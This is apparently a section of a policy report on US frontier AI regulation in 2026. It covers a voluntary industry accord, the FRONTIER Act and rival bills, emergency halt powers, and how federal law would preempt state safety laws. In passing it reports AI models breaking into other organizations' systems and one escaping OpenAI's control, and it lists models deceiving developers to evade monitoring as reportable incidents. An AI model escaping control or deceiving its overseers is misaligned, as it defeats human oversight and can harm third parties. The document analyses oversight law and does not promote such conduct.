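A deception case needs a definite promise, and the accord's wording is weak, as Connor Martin argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* (2026). Martin used to negotiate binding agreements with companies for the US committee that reviews foreign investment. He notes that the signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, which nobody can prove false. He finds the word "will" only where the companies agree to hold regular meetings. The last sentence of the accord is firmer than he allows, since in it the companies "are committed" to the controls and audits. The FTC could use that wording against a company that hired no auditor at all, but it would have much more trouble proving that a company's controls were not "robust".

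The deadlines that the White House announced on 3 December 2026 make the promises easier to test. After a meeting between the administration's AI task force and the six companies, CNA (2026) reported these dates:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce how it will introduce controls that keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways.
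- By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls. Each will also "aim" to have its independent board committee meet to review compliance.

Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31, but they will learn less about the audit's quality, since the companies choose their auditors and the accord does not require them to publish the findings. The announcement set no penalty for missing a deadline.

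Enforcement would also depend on officials who answer to the president. According to Crowell & Moring, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is one of the four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Because its chairman helps run the president's AI policy, the FTC may be slow to sue the companies that signed the president's accord. A later administration could be more willing to sue, but a company can also withdraw its promise, and its conduct after that would be hard to call deceptive.

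### The argument over voluntary rules

The administration's main argument is that heavy regulation would make the United States lose its lead in AI. The June order attributes that lead to the American industry's talent and to the government's refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". On this view, developing AI quickly also improves security, because the country that has the best models first can use them to repair its own software before an enemy attacks it.

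Sacks adds that existing security laws would already punish companies that neglect the risks, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*. Safety advocates reply that those laws apply only after the damage is done. Even then, the laws may not always apply. The federal hacking law that the June order directs prosecutors to use generally requires intentional access to a computer, and a company whose model escapes from a test by accident may not have intended any access. An injured company could still sue for negligence, but it would have to show what reasonable care in testing such a model involves.

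The accord could help with that. Both Arnold & Porter and the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* expect that courts might come to treat its four layers as the normal standard of care, even for companies that did not sign. Cato also values the arrangement's flexibility, because companies can change their controls as models change and hire any auditor they trust without waiting for the government to license one. Mehta thinks companies have good reasons to keep their word, because people will not use products they distrust and many employees are worried by what they see in unreleased models.

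Martin doubts that such motives are strong enough, since the accord doesn't change the commercial reward for testing the limits of new models before a rival does. Events in 2026 partly support him. OpenAI and Anthropic already had published safety frameworks and internal safety teams when their models broke into other organizations' systems. It is unclear whether a statute would have prevented these incidents, and Anthropic found its own by reviewing old tests without any legal order. But the incidents show that good intentions and internal controls can fail together, which is the case for an auditor whom the company does not control. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, welcomed the accord's outside auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of to the company's leaders.

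Voluntary rules also do not cover companies that choose not to adopt them. Cato supports the accord but asks what would happen if a new developer reached the frontier and refused to follow it. The accord calls for "every company" training and deploying frontier models to adopt the four layers, but companies that have not joined have made no commitment to do so. Courts and customers may hold smaller firms to standards that six of their largest competitors wrote. Those competitors face legal risk when they meet to write the standards. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

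Cato also objects to how much discretion the accord leaves the government. The accord lists what companies should do but does not state which sanctions officials may use, who decides whether controls are adequate, or whether a good audit protects a company from further action. An administration could therefore leave one signatory alone and put heavy pressure on another for the same conduct. Cato cites the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a warning. A statute could limit that discretion by defining the duty and the penalty and giving companies a right to appeal.

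## Proposals for a federal statute

Congress could turn the promises in the September 2026 accord into legal duties, with penalties for companies that break them. The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a House bill from July 2026. It would require large developers to follow a published risk plan, report incidents and undergo outside audits. It would also let the secretary of commerce halt a dangerous model, even one that a company uses only in-house. Congress had not passed the bill by early December, and one of its two authors was rewriting it.

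### What a statute could add to an order

An executive order can rely only on the penalties in existing law, such as the $10,000 maximum fine for violating Biden's reporting requirement. Congress can set penalties large enough to matter to a company with billions of dollars in revenue. It can also fund an agency and give it legal powers that a cabinet secretary cannot take away by announcement, whereas CAISI has little money and no such powers.

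A statute can also protect companies from improvised government action. LawAI, a legal think tank, criticizes a recent intervention against one AI company as rushed. Officials used powers that Congress had not designed for frontier AI and gave the company no due process. The FRONTIER Act would require federal officials, including the president, to follow its emergency procedure when restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could still act outside this procedure for other reasons, such as keeping a model away from foreign users.

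### From the June draft to the July bill

The bill began as part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. The draft also covered AI education, the workforce, cybersecurity and research. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill, so its drafters split it up. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

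Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, with two more sponsors from each party. The House referred the bill mainly to its Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

The July bill differs from the June draft in several ways. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the draft's coverage and its limits on state law. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) covers its audit provisions, and MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* covers its funding for CAISI.

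| | June discussion draft | FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July |
|---|---|---|
| Main group of developers | Trained a frontier model and have at least $500 million in annual revenue | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending |
| Outside audits | Every six months | Every year, plus reports at least every six months on the very largest developers |
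| CAISI | A founding statute and $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029 | Not mentioned |
| Limits on state law | End after three years unless Congress renews them | No end date |

The bill as a whole has no sunset clause.

### Which developers the FRONTIER Act covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's 2023 order. The count includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The printed bill gives the figure as "10✖26", but the sponsors' summary confirms that it means 10^26.

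Every company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". Two higher tiers depend on the company's finances over the previous 36 months, and each adds duties to those of the tier below:

- A "large" frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A "very large" one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion.

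Because both conditions must hold, the bill leaves a gap for companies that sell little. A laboratory that spent $1.5 billion a year on research but had no products would not be "large", however powerful its models were. It would have to report serious incidents, and the secretary could halt its models, but it would not need a risk plan or an audit. This omission is odd because the rest of the bill treats internal use as a serious concern.

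Efficient models could also fall outside the bill. It doesn't count the computing used to train a "parent" model or to generate training data, so a small model derived from a much larger one could fall far below the threshold. A new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, would review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with 10^25 operations, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

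### Risk plans, reports and penalties

The duties of large developers center on a "frontier AI framework", a published plan for managing catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

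A developer would explain in its framework how it sets risk thresholds, tests models against them, protects model parameters from theft, and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. The developer would have to follow its framework, and the under secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks through agency rules. If those rules were demanding, they could require more than companies' current voluntary frameworks contain.

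All frontier developers would have to publish a report on each new or substantially modified model by the time they deploy it. They would also have to report "critical safety incidents" to the under secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. Such incidents include theft of a model's parameters, loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

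The maximum penalty for breaking these rules is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A developer that filed an incident report 30 days late could owe $30 million. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, a 3 percent fine under the AI Act would be $600 million, an amount that a single continuing violation would take 600 days to reach under these rules. The US attorney general and state attorneys general who had opted in to receive the reports could sue for the penalty and ask a court to order compliance.

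### Audits and licensed verifiers

The bill provides for two kinds of outside check. One is an annual audit, for which a large developer would hire an auditor to determine whether it had substantially followed its framework. Neither party could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment could not depend on the result. The auditor would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and the developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

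Because a developer can pass such an audit with a weak framework, the very largest developers would also need an "independent verification organization" (IVO) to judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards are adequate. The government would license these organizations and could revoke an organization's license if its methods became obsolete or the models it approved proved too dangerous. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the developer picks its own evaluators, and there is no licensing system.

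An IVO would send each report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, so the developer could not withhold unfavorable findings. If a report arrived on 3 April, the developer would have until 17 April to tell the IVO what it was doing about the recommendations. The IVO would then have seven days to decide whether that was enough, and the developer would report the outcome to the under secretary by 3 May.

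Risk reduction is "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This standard lets an IVO approve a useful model that still carries some danger. But there is no agreed way to weigh, for example, faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic, so two competent IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

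IVOs would also be immune from almost all lawsuits over disasters caused by models they had assessed. Perhaps few organizations would accept the work without that protection, since a single judgment could bankrupt them. But the immunity would remove one reason to be careful, so the official who can revoke their licenses would have to do more to keep them careful.

### Emergency orders

The secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would be much stronger than any in Trump's orders, and it would apply while a model was still in training. A suspension or restriction would normally extend to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs.

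The process starts with a provisional order, usually after the developer has had a chance to fix the problem. If the secretary served one on 1 June, the developer would have until 11 June to request a hearing, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order would lapse by 16 July at the latest. To continue the restriction, the secretary would need to issue a final order with written findings. The final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on new findings.

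The developer could not challenge the provisional order in court until a final order followed, except on constitutional grounds. It might therefore have to keep a model offline for about six weeks before a judge considered the evidence. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could lead to up to ten years in prison.

The bar for using this power is high. The Hugging Face intrusion would probably have required an incident report, provided the model was above the compute threshold, because OpenAI lost control of the model. But the intrusion did not cause anything close to $1 billion in damage, so to halt the model, the secretary would have had to find that it was about to contribute to a far larger disaster.

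Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to have more options before a catastrophe is imminent. The concern is justified, because the bill does not expressly let the under secretary order a developer to fix a serious weakness that poses no imminent danger. If an IVO found such a weakness, officials could order another assessment, and the attorney general could sue if the developer had broken a rule. The bill does call for rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", and a determined official might try to use that phrase to claim the power to order a fix.

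### CAISI's place in the proposals

The June draft would have given CAISI a permanent legal basis. *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, explains that one section formally established the center within the Commerce Department. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) adds that a director appointed by the secretary would have overseen evaluations of American and foreign AI systems. The center's guidelines would have remained voluntary. The draft only authorized the $100 million a year, so Congress would still have had to provide the money in a spending law.

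The FRONTIER Act instead gives the regulatory work to the new under secretary. It authorizes no general funding, although large developers would pay fees to cover the cost of registering them. The under secretary would have legal powers, but CAISI, the testing center, would still depend on the secretary's support unless Congress passed a separate law for it. The under secretary would need staff who could tell a good assessment from a poor one, and CAISI's testers are the obvious source.

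OpenAI proposed a stronger CAISI in its June policy blueprint. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the company wanted the center to become the government's main evaluator of frontier models and to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.

A smaller bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track the same trend. Federal evaluators could ask developers how much of their AI-assisted research takes place without human review, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*. Participation would be voluntary, as one of the bill's sponsors, the North Carolina Republican Pat Harrigan, stressed, so the companies with the most to hide could withhold the figures.

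### Trahan's November rewrite

After the Hugging Face intrusion, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, called for new provisions on containing models, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. Trahan went further in November. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, who cite Politico, she was preparing a version that would make three main changes:

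- It would override state AI laws only if they were less strict than the federal rules.
- It would expand the duty to report safety incidents.
- It would require disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement.

The third change would require developers to report how much of their research is done by AI systems, which the July bill covers only indirectly. Under the bill, large developers would have to send the government a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. But a company could hand most of its research to AI systems and still report in good faith that it saw no catastrophic risk. A specific reporting duty could show officials how quickly AI systems were replacing people in research, even if no single model had crossed a danger threshold.

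Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him. Losing its Republican co-author would make it harder for the bill to win the Republican votes it needs in the Senate.

### Other proposals

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, by the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would require developers of models above 10^26 FLOP to take part in a testing program at the Department of Energy. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes tests by expert attackers and, where feasible, independent assessments. A developer that released a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The FRONTIER Act caps the penalty for most violations at $1 million.

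Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would require a developer to comply with the program before release, which is not the same as requiring it to pass the program's tests. The program is also meant to produce evidence for later rules. Within 360 days, officials would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, which could include licensing or a new agency. MIRI, an organization that warns of human extinction from AI, welcomes this in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* and notes that the bill even includes nationalization as a possible way to prevent or manage superintelligence.

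The White House published its own framework for legislation in March 2026. It has seven pillars, according to Aipolis' *A Framework for Federal AI Policy*, but the administration's priority was to override state AI laws. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* reports that Republican leaders planned to attach the override to a children's online safety package, after two failed attempts to add it to other bills. Overriding state laws would not by itself give federal officials a right to inspect or stop a model.

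Anthropic privately circulated a draft bill, which Politico obtained and reported on in October. Like the FRONTIER Act, it provides for risk plans, incident reports and outside evaluators, but it limits government intervention more tightly. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, and no other agency could suspend one. Evaluators would need only to register with the department, and developers could pay them directly if the fee did not depend on the result.

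Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined stricter ideas on 30 November. They include requiring risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and placing evaluators inside companies with the same access as employees. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* adds that the government could block unsafe models, and that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

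On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers against models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". The Act would let states adopt stricter rules.

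The most restrictive bill comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on developing the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that developers would then need federal approval before deployment, and that some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison.

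| Proposal | Who is covered | What developers must do | Can the government stop a release? | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Developers above 10^26 FLOP, with more duties for bigger companies | Risk plans, incident reports, audits | Yes, if catastrophic risk is imminent | No end date |
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Developers above 10^26 FLOP | Take part in federal testing | Yes, if the developer does not comply with the program | Advice on permanent oversight due within 360 days |
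| Anthropic's draft | The largest developers | Tests, risk plans, incident reports, outside evaluation | Only through a federal judge, if the risk is imminent | No end date reported |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Frontier developers | Risk plans, incident reports, outside checks | Yes, in an emergency | No end date announced |
| Sanders–Casar | Developers of advanced AI | Pause, then get approval before deployment | Yes, by refusing approval | Ban is permanent; pause ends once rules exist |

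### How the proposals deal with the gaps

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers a research model that a company never releases but that its engineers use every day. The FRONTIER Act clearly covers such a model if it is above the compute threshold, although the full set of duties applies only to companies in the higher tiers. Anthropic's June policy framework has a better test for those tiers, because a developer of very large models would qualify by earning more than $500 million a year from AI or by spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A laboratory with no products would then have to write a risk plan if it spent that much on research. Hawley and Blumenthal's ban applies to deployment, so it gives officials less control over a model that stays in-house.

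The FRONTIER Act has the most developed system of outside verification, but it could take years to start. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the rules for licensing independent verification organizations (IVOs) would be due by late August. The very largest developers would have a year from the first license to hire an IVO. If the government issued that license in December 2027, developers could wait until December 2028. If no suitable organization applied, the duty to hire one would never begin. The simpler annual audit would start by March 2028. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would not have to wait for licensed IVOs because it uses government testers, but the Energy Department would have to recruit them.

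**Power to intervene.** The proposals disagree most on who may stop a model and how much proof is needed. Anthropic's draft protects companies from a hostile administration by requiring a judge's approval in advance, but that could cause delays when a model is already loose on the internet. The FRONTIER Act lets the secretary act first and defend the decision later. The AI Kill Switch Act, by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give a similar emergency power to the Department of Homeland Security. It would also require developers to maintain the technical means to slow or shut down their systems, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). This other main provision may be just as useful, because an order to stop could be impossible to carry out without those means.

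### Objections and replies

Critics of the June draft objected mainly to its limits on state law. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of trade unions, said her organization would welcome serious federal rules but would not accept limits on states' power to protect workers. The consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge also objected. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but told Roll Call that it gave too little protection to justify overriding the states (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

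Supporters replied that developers need one national standard. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who sponsored the bill, warned of a "patchwork of fifty different state laws". The July version narrowed the override to disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports, which satisfied some critics. Public Knowledge later called the FRONTIER Act the best proposal so far (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*).

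According to Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which specializes in auditing, called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date but wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. The July text has no such delay. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online critique, adds that the bill does not tie its override of state laws to the new duties, so a court could strike down the duties and leave the override in place. It argues that one extra sentence would fix this.

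In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation doubts that private organizations can verify models soon, because no independent market for such audits exists yet. It wants the government to verify models itself at first and hand over the work gradually. Fathom counters that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than Congress can rewrite the law. The two approaches are compatible. CAISI could check the largest developers until enough private organizations had licenses, but it would need far more money and the power to demand access.

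Industry groups were divided over the June draft. The Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council backed it, but the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that some industry groups opposed it. A common worry is that compliance costs would slow American companies or crush small ones. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and sponsor of the bill, responds in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, that it targets a handful of companies and leaves startups alone. The spending threshold supports his claim, since a company that has spent $1 billion on AI development can afford an annual audit.

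Casar thinks that slowing development is not enough and that Congress must ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Amodei answers that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build such systems first. A domestic statute cannot settle this disagreement, which depends on what other countries do.

### The new Congress and the president's veto

Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a House vote in December. The FRONTIER Act, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the Sanders–Casar bill will lapse if they do not become law before the new Congress begins in January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to introduce them again. The SAFE AI Act is still an outline, and its sponsors are collecting comments before they write the full text. Anthropic's draft needs a member of Congress to introduce it.

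Trahan's rewrite has better prospects than the July version after the November elections. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Democrats have mostly resisted overriding state laws, so the White House framework will be harder to pass. Maloy's support for the SAFE AI Act, which would also let states pass stricter laws, suggests that a few Republicans could accept such a bill.

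Democrats may not pass AI legislation quickly, even with a House majority. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, did not rule out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own authority. In the Senate, Democrats would need votes from at least four Republicans to end debate on an ordinary bill.

President Trump could veto any bill that passes. In September he called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* quotes him as writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. He might still sign a bill that gave him something he wanted, most obviously the override of state laws, but Trahan's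 rewrite removes most of that override.

If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. With all Democrats in favor, supporters would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Only six House Republicans are among the sponsors named here for the FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI outline, the Kill Switch Act and the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. An override is still possible, since Congress passed the annual defense bill over Trump's veto in January 2021 and lawmakers could attach AI rules to a later one.

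A successful veto would leave the United States with the June order and the voluntary accord, probably until a new president takes office in January 2029. Even if a bill became law, Trump's commerce secretary would choose the under secretary and decide whether to issue emergency orders. State attorneys general could sue developers if federal officials did nothing, but the FRONTIER Act would require the attorneys general to opt in first, under rules that the under secretary "may" write. An administration that opposed the law could delay those rules.

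## State laws and federal preemption

State laws impose the binding US duties on companies that make the most capable AI models. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. Each requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious incidents. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court and to withhold some grants from states that have them. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, but Congress can override one, and how far it should do that is one of the main disputes over the FRONTIER Act.

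### The laws of California, New York and Illinois

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill (Goodwin, 2025). The law covers "frontier developers", which have trained or started to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A "large" frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, New York originally counted the cost of training as well, before adopting California's two tiers. Illinois uses the same thresholds.

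The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires every frontier developer to publish a report with each new model and to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. Large developers must also publish a framework that explains how they test for dangerous abilities, protect model parameters from theft and manage the risks of internal use. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Every three months they normally send the office a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use. The law also protects safety staff who report dangers.

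| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
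| Main enforcer | Attorney general | Department of Financial Services | Attorney general |

New York and Illinois set the same maximum penalties, according to Governor Kathy Hochul's announcement of the New York law and the law firm Latham & Watkins. Hochul signed New York's amendments on 27 March 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), they give the state's financial regulator broad power to make rules, so it could add detail without a new vote in the legislature. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in early July, making Illinois the first state to require outside safety audits of frontier developers.

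Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together set a de facto national standard because developers offer the same models nationwide. That standard is fairly weak. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same limit. The Hugging Face intrusion apparently injured nobody, so OpenAI probably did not have to report it to California unless the model had deceived the company to get around its monitoring.

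The penalties are also small. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, even a $3 million penalty is 0.015 percent. SB 53 also does not count each day of delay as a separate violation, which the FRONTIER Act would do. California's penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that trained a frontier model would have to report a critical incident but could not be fined under that clause for failing to do so.

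### Express and implied preemption

Article VI of the Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, so a state law has no effect where it conflicts with federal law. This is called preemption. It is express when Congress specifies in a statute which state laws are overridden, and implied when Congress did not address the issue but a court finds that the state law is incompatible with federal law.

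Courts find implied preemption mainly when federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves no room for state rules in the same field, or when a state rule conflicts with federal law. A conflict exists if nobody could obey both laws or if the state rule obstructs Congress's goals.

A state rule can be stricter than a federal one without conflicting with it. In *Florida Lime & Avocado Growers v. Paul* (1963), the Supreme Court considered a California law that barred the sale of avocados with less than 8 percent oil. Federal rules tested the maturity of Florida avocados differently, and some fruit that passed the federal test failed California's. The Court found no preemption, since growers could satisfy both by leaving the fruit on the tree longer. But in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), it found that federal law preempted a lawsuit claiming that a 1987 car should have had an airbag. Federal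 regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice of safety devices, and a state-law duty to install airbags would have removed that choice.

Congress can avoid such arguments by stating whether its law is a floor or a ceiling. A federal floor displaces weaker state laws but lets stricter ones stand, while a ceiling displaces the stricter ones too. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Roll Call that the June discussion draft would turn the existing floor of state laws into a federal ceiling, which he called a "generational mistake".

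### What Order 14365 tries instead

Article VI lists the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties as supreme over state law, but not executive orders. The rule from the steel seizure case, that an order must rest on the Constitution or an act of Congress, also applies to orders that would override state law. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), President George W. Bush had told state courts to carry out an international court's judgment about Mexican prisoners. Texas refused, and the Supreme Court sided with Texas because no law gave the president the power to make the judgment binding on the states.

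No statute gives the president a general power to cancel state AI laws, as Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, notes in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025). Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, therefore works indirectly. It aims for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "50 discordant State ones" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

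The executive order told the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). The task force still has to persuade a judge, and without a federal statute on frontier models, it has little basis for a preemption claim. It can argue that a state law unconstitutionally burdens interstate commerce, but in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the pork came from other states.

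**Broadband grants.** The order makes states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for "non-deployment" funds from a $42.5 billion federal program that extends internet access. These funds are what remains after a state has paid for building networks. A state could argue in court that Congress created the program in 2021 without any condition about AI, and that the president cannot add one. But a governor who needs the money may prefer changing a law to waiting years for a ruling.

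The FTC took a third approach on 1 July 2026, when it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Under the statement, federal law would impliedly preempt a law like Colorado's AI Act to the extent that they conflict. In Order 14365, the president had asked the FTC to explain when a state law that makes developers alter a model's truthful outputs conflicts with the federal ban on deceptive business practices.

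EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement does not bind courts, though a judge might find its reasoning persuasive. The theory also fits SB 53 poorly, because the law requires companies to disclose and manage risks, not to change a model's answers.

By late November 2026, neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had led to a court ruling on preemption. The best chance of one so far was in Colorado, where the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI both sued over the state's 2024 AI Act. That law dealt with discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring, not with frontier models. Before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026 that relies mainly on notices to the people affected.

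### A 72-hour deadline and a 15-day deadline

Illinois will require developers to report an incident within 72 hours. If a new federal law allowed 15 days, a developer that learned of an incident at 9 a.m. on 1 March 2027 would have to report it to Illinois by 9 a.m. on 4 March and to the federal government by 16 March. The June draft had a 15-day deadline, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), but the July version of the FRONTIER Act shortened it to 72 hours.

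If the federal law sets a ceiling, the state deadline is void. The developer can wait until 16 March to report, and the state may learn nothing before then, or ever, if the law requires reports only to the federal government. If the federal law sets a floor, the state deadline stands because it is stricter, so the developer must report to the state by 4 March and to the federal government by 16 March. A floor would still override another state's 30-day deadline, because that is looser than the federal one.

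If Congress wrote neither a floor nor a ceiling, a court would have to decide whether the federal law preempts the state law. The developer could obey both laws by reporting within 72 hours, as the avocado growers could by picking late. But it might argue, as in the airbag case, that Congress chose 15 days so that companies could investigate before reporting, and that a 72-hour rule defeats this purpose.

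Laws usually differ in several ways at once, which makes them harder to compare than two numbers. Suppose the state's 72-hour rule covers only incidents that injure someone, while the federal 15-day rule covers every loss of control. The state law then has a shorter deadline, but the federal law is broader. Someone has to decide which is "more protective", and whether to compare the laws as a whole or one provision at a time.

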